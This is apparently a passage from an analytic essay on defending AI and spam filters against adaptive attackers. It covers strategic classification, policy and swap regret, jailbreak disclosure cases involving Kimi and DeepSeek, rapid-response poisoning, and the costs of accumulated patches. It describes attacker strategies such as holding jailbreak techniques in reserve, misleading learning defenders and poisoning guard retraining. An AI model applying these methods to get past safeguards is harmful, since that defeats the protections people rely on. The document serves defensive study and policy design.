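Even a defender that responds late faces attackers who react to what it does. The usual model makes the defender the leader, because it deploys a filter and attackers respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how often each side updates. If one side updates much faster, it can settle on its best reply before the slower side moves again. The slower side then has to choose its move expecting that reply, which makes it the leader.

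Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, a spammer's best response is to write mail that gets past it. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their mail once a week, most of a week's spam goes through a filter that has already adapted to it.

The two-filter game shows how much response speed matters. If the attacker switches attacks once a week and the defender switches filters every hour, the defender loses the first hour of each week, or 0.6% of the time. If the attacker can switch every hour and the defender only once a week, the defender wins at most the first hour and loses at least 99.4% of the time.

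Frequent updates help only if attack reports arrive quickly. A defender that can switch filters every hour but learns of each attack a day late loses 25 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 15%. If reports take a week, hourly retraining gains nothing.

Following is never worse than leading in a game where one side's loss is the other's gain. Filtering isn't exactly such a game, and Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides can benefit when the defender follows. Suppose a marketplace predicts sellers' quality, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from a feature that equals their quality when they are honest. Sellers can inflate the feature by up to 2. The marketplace's prediction is the feature times a weight *θ*.

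If the marketplace leads, sellers inflate by the full 2 for any positive weight it chooses. Its best choice is *θ* = 1/5, which gives it a loss of 0.4 (half the average squared error) and the sellers an advantage of 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. If the sellers lead, they know the marketplace will respond to an inflation of *μ* with the weight 1/(1 + *μ*²). Their advantage is then *μ*/(1 + *μ*²), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at *μ* = 1, where the marketplace loses only 0.25. The sellers hold back because the marketplace would soon give a heavily inflated feature little weight.

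Zrnic and colleagues prove that when only bad senders disguise themselves from a classifier, neither side does worse if those senders lead. In their simulations, the benefit was clear when bad senders made up at least half of the population and could change their features a lot. It disappeared when bad senders made up only 10% or could change their features only a little.

These results hold only if the defender and the attackers adapt at very different speeds. They also assume that the attackers form one population that adapts at a steady pace the defender can measure. But some spammers adapt much faster than others, and a defender that is faster than most of them can still be slower than the few who matter most.

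Developers of language models usually adapt more slowly than attackers. An attacker who tries one prompt a minute makes about 10,000 attempts in a week, so a guard that changes once a month leaves time for a long search. With time to tune their attacks, Nasr and colleagues got past most of the published defenses they tried.

### Defenses that change with every query

Goodfellow's *A Research Agenda* (2019) proposed the extreme version of fast updating, a model that changes with every use. He called any fixed model a "sitting duck", even one that randomizes its answers, because an attacker who finds one weak point can keep using it.

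His simplest attack takes ordinary examples and sends them one at a time until the classifier makes a mistake, then sends the same example again and again. A classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after 50 examples on average. If the attacker can send 10,000 examples, it causes mistakes on nearly all of the other 9,950. How well it does depends on how many queries it gets before the defense changes, assuming that each change fixes the mistake it found:

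| Queries before the defense changes | Share on which the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

Making the classifier more accurate helps little. Holding an attacker with 10,000 queries to a 5% success rate would require cutting the classifier's error rate from 2% to about 0.01%. A classifier that answers at random with fixed odds does better, but if it is more likely to be wrong than right on even one example, the attacker can keep using that example and succeed more than half the time.

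Goodfellow illustrates a changing defense with a classifier that remembers every input and declines to judge repeats. The attacker can no longer reuse a mistake, so its success rate falls to at most 2%. He presents this as a demonstration, not a practical defense. If two people receive the same legitimate newsletter, the second query looks like an attack. An attacker can also make small changes so that no input is an exact repeat. And an attacker with a private copy of the model can collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and use each one once, which at a 2% error rate means testing about 500,000 examples offline.

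The memory therefore protects a model only if attackers have to query it to find its weak points. Goodfellow hoped for defenses that update so unpredictably that even a leaked copy would quickly become useless. He also expected that models that change would need other measures, including declining to answer, asking for correct labels on suspicious inputs, and limiting how many queries each user can make.

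Limiting queries gives the defender more time to update before an attack succeeds. If an attacker needs 50 tries and the defender updates weekly, a limit of seven queries a day keeps one account to 49 tries between updates. However, an attacker with ten accounts could make 70 tries in a day, and few chatbot users would accept a limit of seven messages a day. The risk of a failed try also matters. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded gate, and each failure risks arrest. Someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector misses risks almost nothing. A person testing jailbreaks on a chatbot is usually closer to the uploader's situation than the intruder's.

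Researchers have built defenses that adapt while in use, mostly for image classifiers, but the early results were poor. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these defenses with attacks designed for each one. None improved significantly on good fixed defenses. They also measured how much each defense slowed classification. The table gives five of the nine, with the share of deliberately altered images that each classified correctly.

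| How the defense adapts | Claimed | Measured | Same model without adapting | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Cleans it with a self-supervised network | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Cleans it with the help of extra images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Cleans it with a handwritten objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
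| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |

Four of the nine defenses made an already robust model slightly weaker. The defense in the first row added a lot of robustness to an unprotected model, but it stayed far behind the best fixed ones. The developers of all nine had overestimated how robust their defenses were, partly because standard attack programs don't work properly on a model that runs an optimization before answering.

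This is weaker evidence against Goodfellow's proposal than it first appears. The defenses in the study adapt to each image by a fixed procedure, and Croce and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew this procedure and could include it in the search. Goodfellow wanted a model whose behavior depends on what it has seen before. The closest test of that idea for language models is the prompt rewriter of Kaneko and colleagues. Updating it during use helped, but attackers using search still succeeded on about a third of requests.

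### How jailbreaks come to light

A developer can learn of a jailbreak from its own monitoring, its testers or outside reports. These sources find different attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company's automated attacker found strategies that had appeared in neither its human testing campaign nor outside reports. OpenAI also feeds techniques it sees real attackers use into the same rehearsal loop. One of the internal discoveries led to a security update for the browser, but the post doesn't say when it was made, so the time to repair is unknown.

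Monitoring works best against attackers who have to keep coming back, because an attacker who needs only one answer can be detected in only one conversation. Anthropic recently said that it had identified and disrupted attempts to use one of its models to help develop biological weapons.

Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, give anyone who finds one a reason to disclose it instead of using or selling it. They also force the company to assign people to read the reports.

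When several companies share a weakness, an outside coordinator can help. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the companies concerned, published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on models from several developers (Cullen, 2025). According to the note, two outsiders, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle, had each reported one. Various affected companies changed their services to block the jailbreaks.

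The note lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek as not affected. DeepSeek received notice on March 6, 2025, and its entry changed in late April, about seven weeks later. These dates cover the exchange of statements and don't show whether or when the model changed. In a reply that CERT/CC published, DeepSeek classified the report as a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. A developer that takes this view may respond more slowly to a jailbreak than to a software flaw.

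### From a report to a repair

Once a developer has an example of an attack, the technical fix can be quick, as it was for Hotmail's spam filters and the guards in the rapid response experiments. The slower steps are noticing the attack, getting the report to someone who can act on it and deciding to act.

A 2026 case shows how long those steps can take. Mindgard, a company that sells security tests of AI systems, found in July that it could get two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to ignore their safeguards and give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on reporting by the BBC, gives these dates:

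| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | Mindgard emails Moonshot |
| About a week later | Mindgard writes again |
| September 12 | Mindgard publishes its findings on its blog |
| September | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, after which Moonshot contacts Mindgard |
| September 30 | Moonshot is conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard |

By Mindgard's account, Moonshot had therefore left the report unanswered for at least 47 days. Another attacker trying once a minute could have made about 68,000 attempts in that time. A defender who played one round a day and always learned of attacks 47 days late would have a regret bound almost seven times that of a defender who learned of them at once.

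Mindgard has a commercial interest in the story. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, another account of the BBC's reporting, notes that Mindgard did not show whether Kimi's dangerous answers would work in practice. Moonshot welcomed outside scrutiny and said that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. Both companies could be right, because a model can refuse nearly every request in a fixed set of test questions and still answer them all once someone finds a new jailbreak. GPT-3.5 similarly resisted old jailbreaks better than new ones.

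Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defended publishing by saying that the company had told Moonshot first and withheld the essential details of its method. Withholding those details makes publication less useful to attackers, but it also prevents other developers from checking their own models for the same weakness.

Public cases like this one give a distorted picture of typical repair times, because a developer who fixes a jailbreak the day after a report usually has no reason to announce it, while one who doesn't reply may end up in the news. The two cases show that the human steps can take weeks, but neither includes a date when a repair reached users.

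Finding a problem quickly sometimes makes little difference. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two bodies test AI models for the British and US governments. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, reports that they published their assessment on July 23, a week after the release, and found that the safeguards had failed to stop the model from helping with offensive cyber operations. The weights were still published.

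Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights fell on the day Mindgard sent its first email, so even an immediate reply could have protected only Moonshot's own service. Moonshot can add a guard model to that service or retrain the model behind it, but it can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Callahan also notes that the safeguards on Moonshot's own interface don't apply to copies that people host themselves.

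## Attackers who plan around the updates

Attackers benefit most from slow repairs when they know how long the repairs take. An attacker who plans around the repairs may pass up an easy gain now for a larger one later.

### Holding techniques in reserve

Suppose an attacker knows six techniques that the defender has never seen and needs only one working technique to get in. The defender patches each technique five days after its first use. If the attacker uses all six on the first day, it loses access after five days. If it uses one at a time and switches whenever a patch arrives, it has access for 30 days, even though the defender patches just as fast.

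Holding techniques back helps an attacker because a second technique adds nothing while the first still works. But a held technique can stop working before the attacker uses it, either because a patch for another technique also stops it or because a rival uses it and the defender patches it. The table shows the attacker's expected access if each unused technique has a given chance of being lost in every five-day period.

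| Chance of losing each unused technique per period | Expected days of access |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 30% | 17 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 90% | 7 |

A patch that also stops related techniques can help the defender as much as a faster patch. If the defender cut its repair time to two days but each patch stopped only the technique it was written for, the attacker would have 12 days of access. That is about the same as with a five-day patch that has an even chance of stopping each of the other techniques.

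Rival attackers can unintentionally undo the benefit of holding techniques back. Suppose ten attackers all know the same six techniques, and each starts with one chosen at random. Each holds back five techniques, but together they use about five of the six in the first five days. They could all have 30 days only by agreeing on the order in which to use the techniques, and any one of them could break the agreement.

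If the ten attackers know entirely different techniques, their rivals don't affect them. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a finding that independent searchers rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of hundreds of browser vulnerabilities over three years. At 4%, the chance that someone else finds a particular technique during a 25-day wait is about 0.1%. The overlap is probably much higher among people who copy jailbreaks from the same websites.

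Axelrod and Iliev also consider an attacker with a single technique, who is waiting for an occasion important enough to use it. They describe the technique by its persistence *P*, the chance that it still works next period if the attacker doesn't use it, and its stealth *S*, the chance that it still works if the attacker does. The attacker uses it only when the stakes reach some threshold. If *q* is the chance of that in any period, *G* the average gain when it happens and *w* the discount on future gains, the value *V* of the technique satisfies

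*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

In their example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Using the technique halves its chance of surviving the year, and *w* is 0.9.

| Persistence | Value if the attacker always uses it | Best threshold | Value with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 5.47 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 4 | 7.69 |

An attacker whose technique will soon stop working should use it immediately, however low the stakes. Waiting makes sense when the technique will last, using it would reveal it to the defender, and a few occasions matter far more than the rest. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers has no reason to wait, because every week is about as good as any other. When attackers are waiting for a big occasion, a defender can see few attacks even though the attackers still hold good techniques.

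Many attackers who use one technique at a time aren't planning. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that attackers who go after large numbers of ordinary computers keep using an exploit until it stops being profitable, because building a new one takes a lot of work. They tested this on about two million records of attacks from the security company Symantec. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. Attackers also rarely used two different flaws in the same version of a program. The one clear exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7 whose exploit code was almost identical, so the second exploit took almost no work to build.

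The evidence doesn't prove that attackers avoid work. Allodi and colleagues couldn't tell which attacks came from the same person, and they say a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern. Their full model also explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

A patch interrupts an attacker who has put off building the next exploit, but not one who has techniques in reserve. If an attacker needs 20 days to build each new exploit and the defender patches in five, the attacker has access for five days in every 25. An attacker with a reserve keeps access until the reserve runs out. Patching still works against this attacker, but if the reserve holds five techniques, the defender may see no benefit from the first five patches.

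### Policy regret

Ordinary regret can't detect this kind of planning, because it compares filters on the attacks that actually came. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the attacker reacts to the defender's real choices while the defender secretly plays something else. They define policy regret as the defender's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had really used the best fixed choice from the start, with attackers reacting to that choice. If ℓₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) is the loss in round *t* after the choices *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, policy regret is

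Σ ℓₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ ℓₜ(*y*, …, *y*).

Suppose an email provider can either reject suspicious mail with an error notice or drop it silently. Dropping it costs more on any given day, because honest senders don't learn that their mail failed. But an error notice tells spammers that they need to change their messages, so the next day's spam is better disguised. The daily losses are:

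| What the provider did yesterday | Loss if it rejects openly today | Loss if it drops silently today |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected openly | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dropped silently | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Open rejection loses less than silent dropping on any given day, whatever the provider did the day before, so a no-regret learner that compares the two on each day's mail will settle on open rejection. If spammers start out uninformed, a provider that always rejects openly loses 599.5 over 1,000 days. Silent dropping would have lost 799.4 against the same mail, so the provider has no ordinary regret. But a provider that had dropped mail silently from the start would have lost only 200, about a third as much, so the policy regret of open rejection is 399.5.

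A provider would normally compare the two options by running stored mail through both. This makes the wrong choice look better, because the stored mail comes from spammers who were already reacting to open rejection. Facebook's method of withholding a response from a small group of users has the same limitation, because both groups face attackers who have adapted to the response most users get.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. In this example, the provider that always drops mail silently has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 100 because open rejection would have lost only 100 against the same mail. A provider here has to choose which kind of regret to avoid.

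Arora and colleagues propose changing the defense less often. The learner keeps each choice for a whole batch of rounds, then updates once using the average loss it suffered. With ten-day batches, open rejection loses at least 0.55 a day on average. Silent dropping loses at most 0.26, even if the provider was rejecting openly just before, so the learner now finds the better policy.

Batching works if attackers react only to the last *m* rounds and the batches are longer than *m*, but the guarantee is weaker. For a learner that sees only the loss of the option it used, the bound on regret over *T* rounds grows as *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. With two options, a million rounds and attackers who react to the previous round, the bound on policy regret is about 4.3% of rounds, compared with about 0.3% for the original learner's ordinary regret. The best batch length in this case is about 47 rounds.

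No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an attacker with unlimited memory. Suppose a defender chooses among ten filters. At least one of them has a 1/10 or greater chance of being used first, and an attacker who knows the defender's odds can pick that filter in advance. If the defender uses it in round 1, the attacker sends something that beats every filter in every later round. Otherwise the attacker does nothing. Over 1,000 rounds the defender loses at least 99.9 rounds on average, while a defender who had kept any other filter throughout would have lost none. Ordinary regret is zero, because after round 1 every filter does equally badly.

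Few real attackers would punish a defender forever for one choice of filter, but some early mistakes do have lasting effects. For example, if a first release lets attackers copy the model and look for its weaknesses offline, no later update can undo that. The theorem shows that no learning rule is guaranteed to avoid every mistake of this sort.

Arora and colleagues also describe a less extreme attacker, who runs a copy of the defender's learning algorithm and sets each filter's loss equal to the probability that the algorithm would choose it. The algorithm ends up choosing evenly among its filters and loses at a constant rate forever. A defender who always kept one filter would do much better, because the attacker's copy would stop choosing that filter and the attacker would then stop attacking it.

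### What an attacker can get from a learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much an attacker can gain by knowing that the defender learns. They compare this gain with the attacker's Stackelberg value, the most it could average per round if it announced fixed odds over its attacks and the defender responded with the best filter.

They show that the attacker can get nearly this much or more from any no-regret learner, provided that none of the defender's filters is redundant. The attacker plays those odds every round, tilted slightly so that the intended filter is the defender's only best reply. Each round in which the defender uses another filter adds to its regret, so a no-regret learner can do this only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. Learning therefore puts the defender in the follower's position,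 even though it deploys its filter first in each round.

Sometimes the attacker can get more. In an example adapted from Deng and colleagues, the attacker can send a decoy or a real attack, and the defender has three filters. Each cell gives the attacker's gain followed by the defender's.

| | Filter L | Filter M | Filter R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Real attack | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

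Filter M works well against real attacks but poorly against decoys. If the attacker announces that it will send real attacks more than half the time, the defender uses M and the attacker loses 2 per round. If it sends them half the time or less, its average gain is at most 0 against every filter. The attacker's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now let the defender use whichever filter has the best total so far, with L chosen at the start. The attacker sends 500 decoys and then 500 real attacks:

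1. During the decoys, L builds up a total of 5, R stays at 0 and M falls to −500. The defender uses L, and the attacker gains nothing.
2. After about five real attacks, L has lost its lead and the defender switches to R.
3. R stays at 0 while M climbs back from −500, and M only catches up at the very end. The defender uses R for about 495 rounds, and the attacker gains 2 in each.

The attacker gains about 990, or nearly 1 per round. The decoys work by ruining the record of the one filter that could stop the real attacks. An attacker can exploit multiplicative weights the same way in a long enough game, because that algorithm also puts nearly all its weight on the filters with the best totals.

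The defender's total is 0, the same as the best fixed filter would have earned, so it has no regret. It has also done no worse than it would have against an attacker playing the Stackelberg odds. In this game, the defender still gets everything its learning algorithm guarantees despite the attacker's extra gain, but it missed about 495 points that it could have earned by switching to M. A provider that cares about the attacker's success for its own sake should include that in its losses, which changes the game.

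### Swap regret

The defender in the example should have noticed that whenever it used R, M would have been better. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It compares the defender's result with what it would have had under the best rule of the form "every time I used this filter, use that one instead", where each filter can have its own replacement:

max over *π* of Σ [*u*ₜ(*π*(*x*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*x*ₜ)].

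Here *x*ₜ is the filter used in round *t*, *u*ₜ gives each filter's payoff in that round, and *π* assigns a replacement to each filter. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every filter with the same one. In the example, replacing R with M would have raised the payoff by 1 in each of about 495 rounds, and replacing L would not have raised it at all, so the swap regret is about 495.

Deng and colleagues prove that, against a defender with no swap regret, an attacker's average gain can't exceed its Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount. In the rounds where the defender used a particular filter, that filter must be nearly the best reply to the mix of attacks, because otherwise a replacement would have done much better and the defender would have had swap regret. The Stackelberg value is the most an attacker can gain from any mix of attacks when the defender plays a best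 reply, so the attacker gains at most about that much in those rounds. The same holds for every filter, and so for the whole game.

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Their method runs one copy of the algorithm for each filter, and each copy learns what would have been better in the rounds when the defender was likely to use that filter. Because each copy learns from only part of the record, the stronger guarantee takes more rounds to become useful.

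A defender doesn't always need an algorithm with no swap regret to be safe from attackers who plan ahead. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, any no-regret learner is safe, because the limit on its average loss holds against these attackers too. A defender choosing between only two filters is also safe in any game, because no regret then implies no swap regret. The only comparison that swap regret adds is with exchanging the two filters, and the regret against that is the sum of the regrets against always using one and always using the other.

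Deployed filters rarely meet these conditions exactly. Blocking a legitimate message hurts the provider without helping the spammer, and the spammer pays to send mail that costs the provider little to block. A provider that chooses among many filters in such a game has reason to check its swap regret. It can do this by looking at the days each filter was running and checking whether another filter would have done better on those days.

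To exploit a learner like this, an attacker has to know each filter's record roughly and play hundreds of unprofitable rounds. Finding the best plan is also hard in general. Deng and colleagues describe the problem as steering the learner's records through a space with one dimension per filter, and leave open how to compute the best route. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) continues work on this question.

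### Slowing down to keep attackers honest

An attacker can also mislead a defender who is trying to learn the attacker's goals. Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, and loses 4 if an attack succeeds at the first target and 1 if it succeeds at the second. The attacker wants only the second. A defender who knew this would guard the second target all the time and lose nothing.

The attacker can pretend to want whatever hurts the defender most. While the defender tests different guard probabilities, the attacker attacks the first target whenever it is guarded less than 80% of the time, and otherwise attacks the second. The defender concludes that the attacker's interests are exactly opposite to its own and guards the first target 80% of the time, because the expected loss is then 0.8 at either target. The attacker can then attack the second target and succeed four times in five.

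The defender has ended up with its maximin strategy, the best choice against the worst possible attacker, which it could have worked out without any learning. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* finds that manipulation normally leads to this result. It proposes that the defender commit in advance to a policy that specifies which odds it will use for each thing it might learn, and that the policy be designed to account for the attacker's incentive to lie.

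Haghtalab and colleagues instead have the defender wait before using what it has learned. Lying hurts the attacker right away, in the example because it attacks a target it doesn't want, and helps it only after the defender reacts. If the delay is long enough, an impatient attacker does better by not lying.

In their model, the attacker gains at most 1 per round and values a gain in the next round at *γ* times a gain now, with *γ* between 0 and 1. One reason for impatience is that the attacker may not be around for long. If the defender doesn't react to any action for *D* rounds, everything the attacker could gain from influencing it is worth at most

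*γ*ᴰ + *γ*ᴰ⁺¹ + … = *γ*ᴰ/(1 − *γ*).

The attacker will therefore never give up more than this amount now. To bring it down to *ε*, a delay of ln(1/(*ε*(1 − *γ*)))/(1 − *γ*) rounds is enough. For *ε* = 0.01:

| *γ* | Expected number of rounds the attacker stays | Sufficient delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |

The attacker then acts almost honestly, so the defender needs a learning method that tolerates small lies. Haghtalab and colleagues give one for guarding *n* targets. The defender keeps a range of possible protection levels for each target and tests an allocation in the middle of these ranges. If the attacker chooses a target, that target needs at least about as much protection as it had in the test, so the defender raises its lower limit to slightly below that level, which leaves a margin for lies. The number of tests grows roughly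 in proportion to *n*, compared with *n*³ for the best earlier method.

The defender can also avoid wasting many rounds while it waits to react to a test, by using the best allocation it has found so far. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its total regret grows as *n*(log *T* + 1/(1 − *γ*)), so the attacker's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the defender doesn't know how patient the attacker is, it can run several copies of the method with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine their results.

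This method is impractical against very patient attackers. Axelrod and Iliev's discount factor of 0.9 a year corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.9997 a day, for which the formula gives a delay of 121 years.

### Fast patches and slow updates

Haghtalab and colleagues' advice to delay seems to contradict the case for patching fast. A 70-day delay would give the attacker with six techniques in reserve 420 days of access instead of 30. Stein and colleagues at Facebook preferred an inaccurate response today to an accurate one tomorrow, and rapid response to jailbreaks is based on the same idea.

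The two pieces of advice mostly apply to different kinds of update. When a breach reveals a hole, closing it removes an option from the attacker, whatever the attacker intended. If the patch causes few false positives and leaves other protections in place, the attacker gains nothing by provoking it, and delay only helps the attacker. Moving a guard or replacing one filter with another weakens protection elsewhere, so an attacker can benefit from provoking the change. An attacker can likewise benefit from provoking a defender who raises or lowers a threshold in response to recent attacks.

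A defender can therefore block the observed attack at once with a narrow rule, and wait for a longer record of attacks before shifting resources or retraining the general filter. But a narrow rule does little against altered versions of the attack, as Peng and colleagues found in their experiments with text patterns.

Update speed also affects who leads. In the analysis by Zrnic and colleagues, the side that updates faster becomes the follower. They treat the attackers' pace as fixed, but note that people can sometimes choose their pace strategically. An attacker that deliberately updates slowly against a fast-learning defender takes the leader's position that Deng and colleagues describe, and may gain by doing so in games that aren't zero-sum.

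Rival attackers reduce the need for delay. An attacker who expects rivals to exploit whatever the defender learns, or to make the defender change course again, can't count on benefiting later from lying today, so it acts as if *γ* were small. Delay is most useful against a single attacker, or a coordinated group, that expects to be around for a long time, but not so long that the necessary delay becomes impractical.

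### When attackers write the training data

An attacker can also corrupt the record itself, for example by reporting legitimate mail as spam. A defender who chooses among fixed filters can tolerate a limited amount of this. Suppose an attacker falsifies the recorded losses in *C* of *T* rounds. In each such round, the record can be wrong by at most 1 about the defender's loss and by at most 1 about the best filter's, so multiplicative weights still guarantees

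*L* ≤ *L*ₘᵢₙ + √(*T* ln *N* / 2) + 2*C*.

In the two-filter game over 1,000 rounds, 20 falsified rounds raise the bound on regret from 18.6 to 58.6. The added regret grows at most in proportion to the number of falsified rounds, so an attacker who can falsify 1% of all rounds adds regret of at most about 2% of rounds, however long the game lasts. Corrupted records cause similar problems for learners that see only the loss of the option they used. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme developed a method for this case that runs several copies of the learner with increasing levels of caution. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted it for attackers whose patience is unknown.

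Retraining a filter on examples is much riskier than using them to choose between filters, because the examples determine the filter itself. Suppose an early spam filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. It scores each word by taking the fraction of spam messages that contain it and dividing by the sum of that fraction and the same fraction for legitimate messages. A word that appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones scores 9%, a sign of legitimate mail. If a spammer adds 100 spam messages containing the word to the training data, its score rises to 91%.

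A spammer who supplies about 1% of the spam can make a filter treat a rare word from legitimate mail as a sign of spam. The same attack has less effect on a common word. If a word had appeared in 50 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, the share of messages containing it that are spam would rise only from 9% to 23%. Poisoning therefore works best on features that are rare in the training data, and one message can contain thousands of rare words. The filter then blocks ordinary mail, and the spammer benefits if annoyed users turn it off.

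The added messages in this example really were spam, so checking the labels would not have caught the problem. Spam traps don't help either, because they guarantee only that a message is unwanted, and anyone can send mail to them. Peng and colleagues left open whether attackers could exploit the peculiarities of rapid response. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison such a pipeline so that the updated guard blocks harmless requests or misses attacks.

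A defender can test each retrained filter on messages that attackers couldn't have supplied and keep the old filter if the new one blocks noticeably more of them. This catches broad damage better than narrow damage. If a poisoned update affects only messages about one subject, and those make up one in 10,000 ordinary messages, a test set of 5,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none. The defender would need about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one blocked message would be hard to tell from ordinary false positives.

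Limiting how much any one account or sender can contribute to the training data also helps, unless the attacker has many accounts. A short delay before examples enter the general training set gives defenders time to notice that many of them share an odd feature. The narrow rule can block the original attack in the meantime.

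## What patches cost users, and harms that cannot be undone

Testing a retrained filter on ordinary messages protects users from a poisoned update. It also measures a cost that honest updates have, because a patch that blocks an attack usually blocks some legitimate requests too. Someone also has to write, test and run each patch. The defender's loss over any period is therefore

loss = *hA* + *bF* + *U*,

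where *A* is the number of attacks that get through, *h* the harm each one does, *F* the number of legitimate requests blocked, *b* the cost of blocking one, and *U* the cost of updating and running the defense.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million legitimate requests a day, and attackers start using a new technique 200 times a day. A patch stops the technique but also blocks one legitimate request in 10,000, or 1,000 a day. The patch is worth deploying if a successful attack does more harm than blocking five legitimate requests. A month later, most attackers have given up and the rest try the technique twice a day in total. The patch still blocks 1,000 legitimate requests a day, so it is now worth keeping only if a successful attack does more harm than blocking 500 legitimate requests.

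If the provider adds two such patches a month and each one blocks different requests, after three years 72 patches block 72,000 legitimate requests a day, or 0.7%. A provider that compares each new filter only with the previous one sees an increase of 0.01 percentage points each time and approves all 72. To notice the total increase, it also has to compare each filter with one from at least a year earlier.

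Some benchmarks now measure both kinds of error on the same model. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism with a corresponding harmless prompt. A model gets one score for harmful answers and another for refusing the harmless prompts.

### Why patches pile up

*Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, a 2016 Microsoft Research report by Katz and Livshits, argues that defenders often can't prove that a protection has outlived its usefulness, so they rarely retire it. Attackers abandon old methods for more profitable ones, but the protections stay, along with their false positives and running costs.

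Their evidence comes mainly from Snort, a program that checks network traffic against signatures, patterns typical of known attacks. For a later version of the work, published in *Security*, Katz and Livshits (2018) collected 40,884 signatures from the daily updates between December 2007 and September 2016. Maintainers added far more signatures than they removed. Katz and Livshits also measured how long Snort, a virus scanner and a browser's ad blocker took to check the same material with lists of different lengths. In all three, the time rose roughly linearly with the length of the list.

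Deciding which signatures to remove is hard because a signature can stop matching attacks for two reasons that look the same in the record. Attackers may have lost interest for some unrelated reason, which makes the signature useless, or the signature may be keeping them away, and removing it would bring them back. SpamAssassin's developers lost some protection against old spam when they removed rules for the 2009 release.

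Katz and Livshits suggest running each signature on only a share of the traffic. The defender chooses the shares to minimize

false positives + *β* × missed attacks,

where *β* is the cost of a missed attack relative to a false positive. A signature for a rare attack gets a low share, but not zero. Suppose the defender runs one on 5% of traffic. If the attack comes back at 200 uses a day, the signature catches it after 20 uses on average, or about two and a half hours, and the defender can return the signature to full use. Until then, it causes only a twentieth of its usual false positives. Random spot checks of chatbot conversations work in the same way.

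An attacker who needs to succeed only once still gets past a check that runs on 5% of traffic 95% of the time. Katz and Livshits therefore recommend checking a minimum share of traffic that rises with the severity of the attack. They also warn that partial checks distort estimates of how common each attack is. If one signature runs on all traffic and another on a tenth of it, the second will record a tenth as many detections of an equally common attack, and the defender may then cut its share further. Giving more weight to detections from lightly used signatures corrects for this.

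They tested the method in a simulation covering about nine years, using the 3,029 signatures whose lifespans they could establish. The simulated defender recalculated the shares every three days. The method removed about 9.2 million false positives, roughly 20% of the total, but the defender missed a moderate number of attacks as a result.

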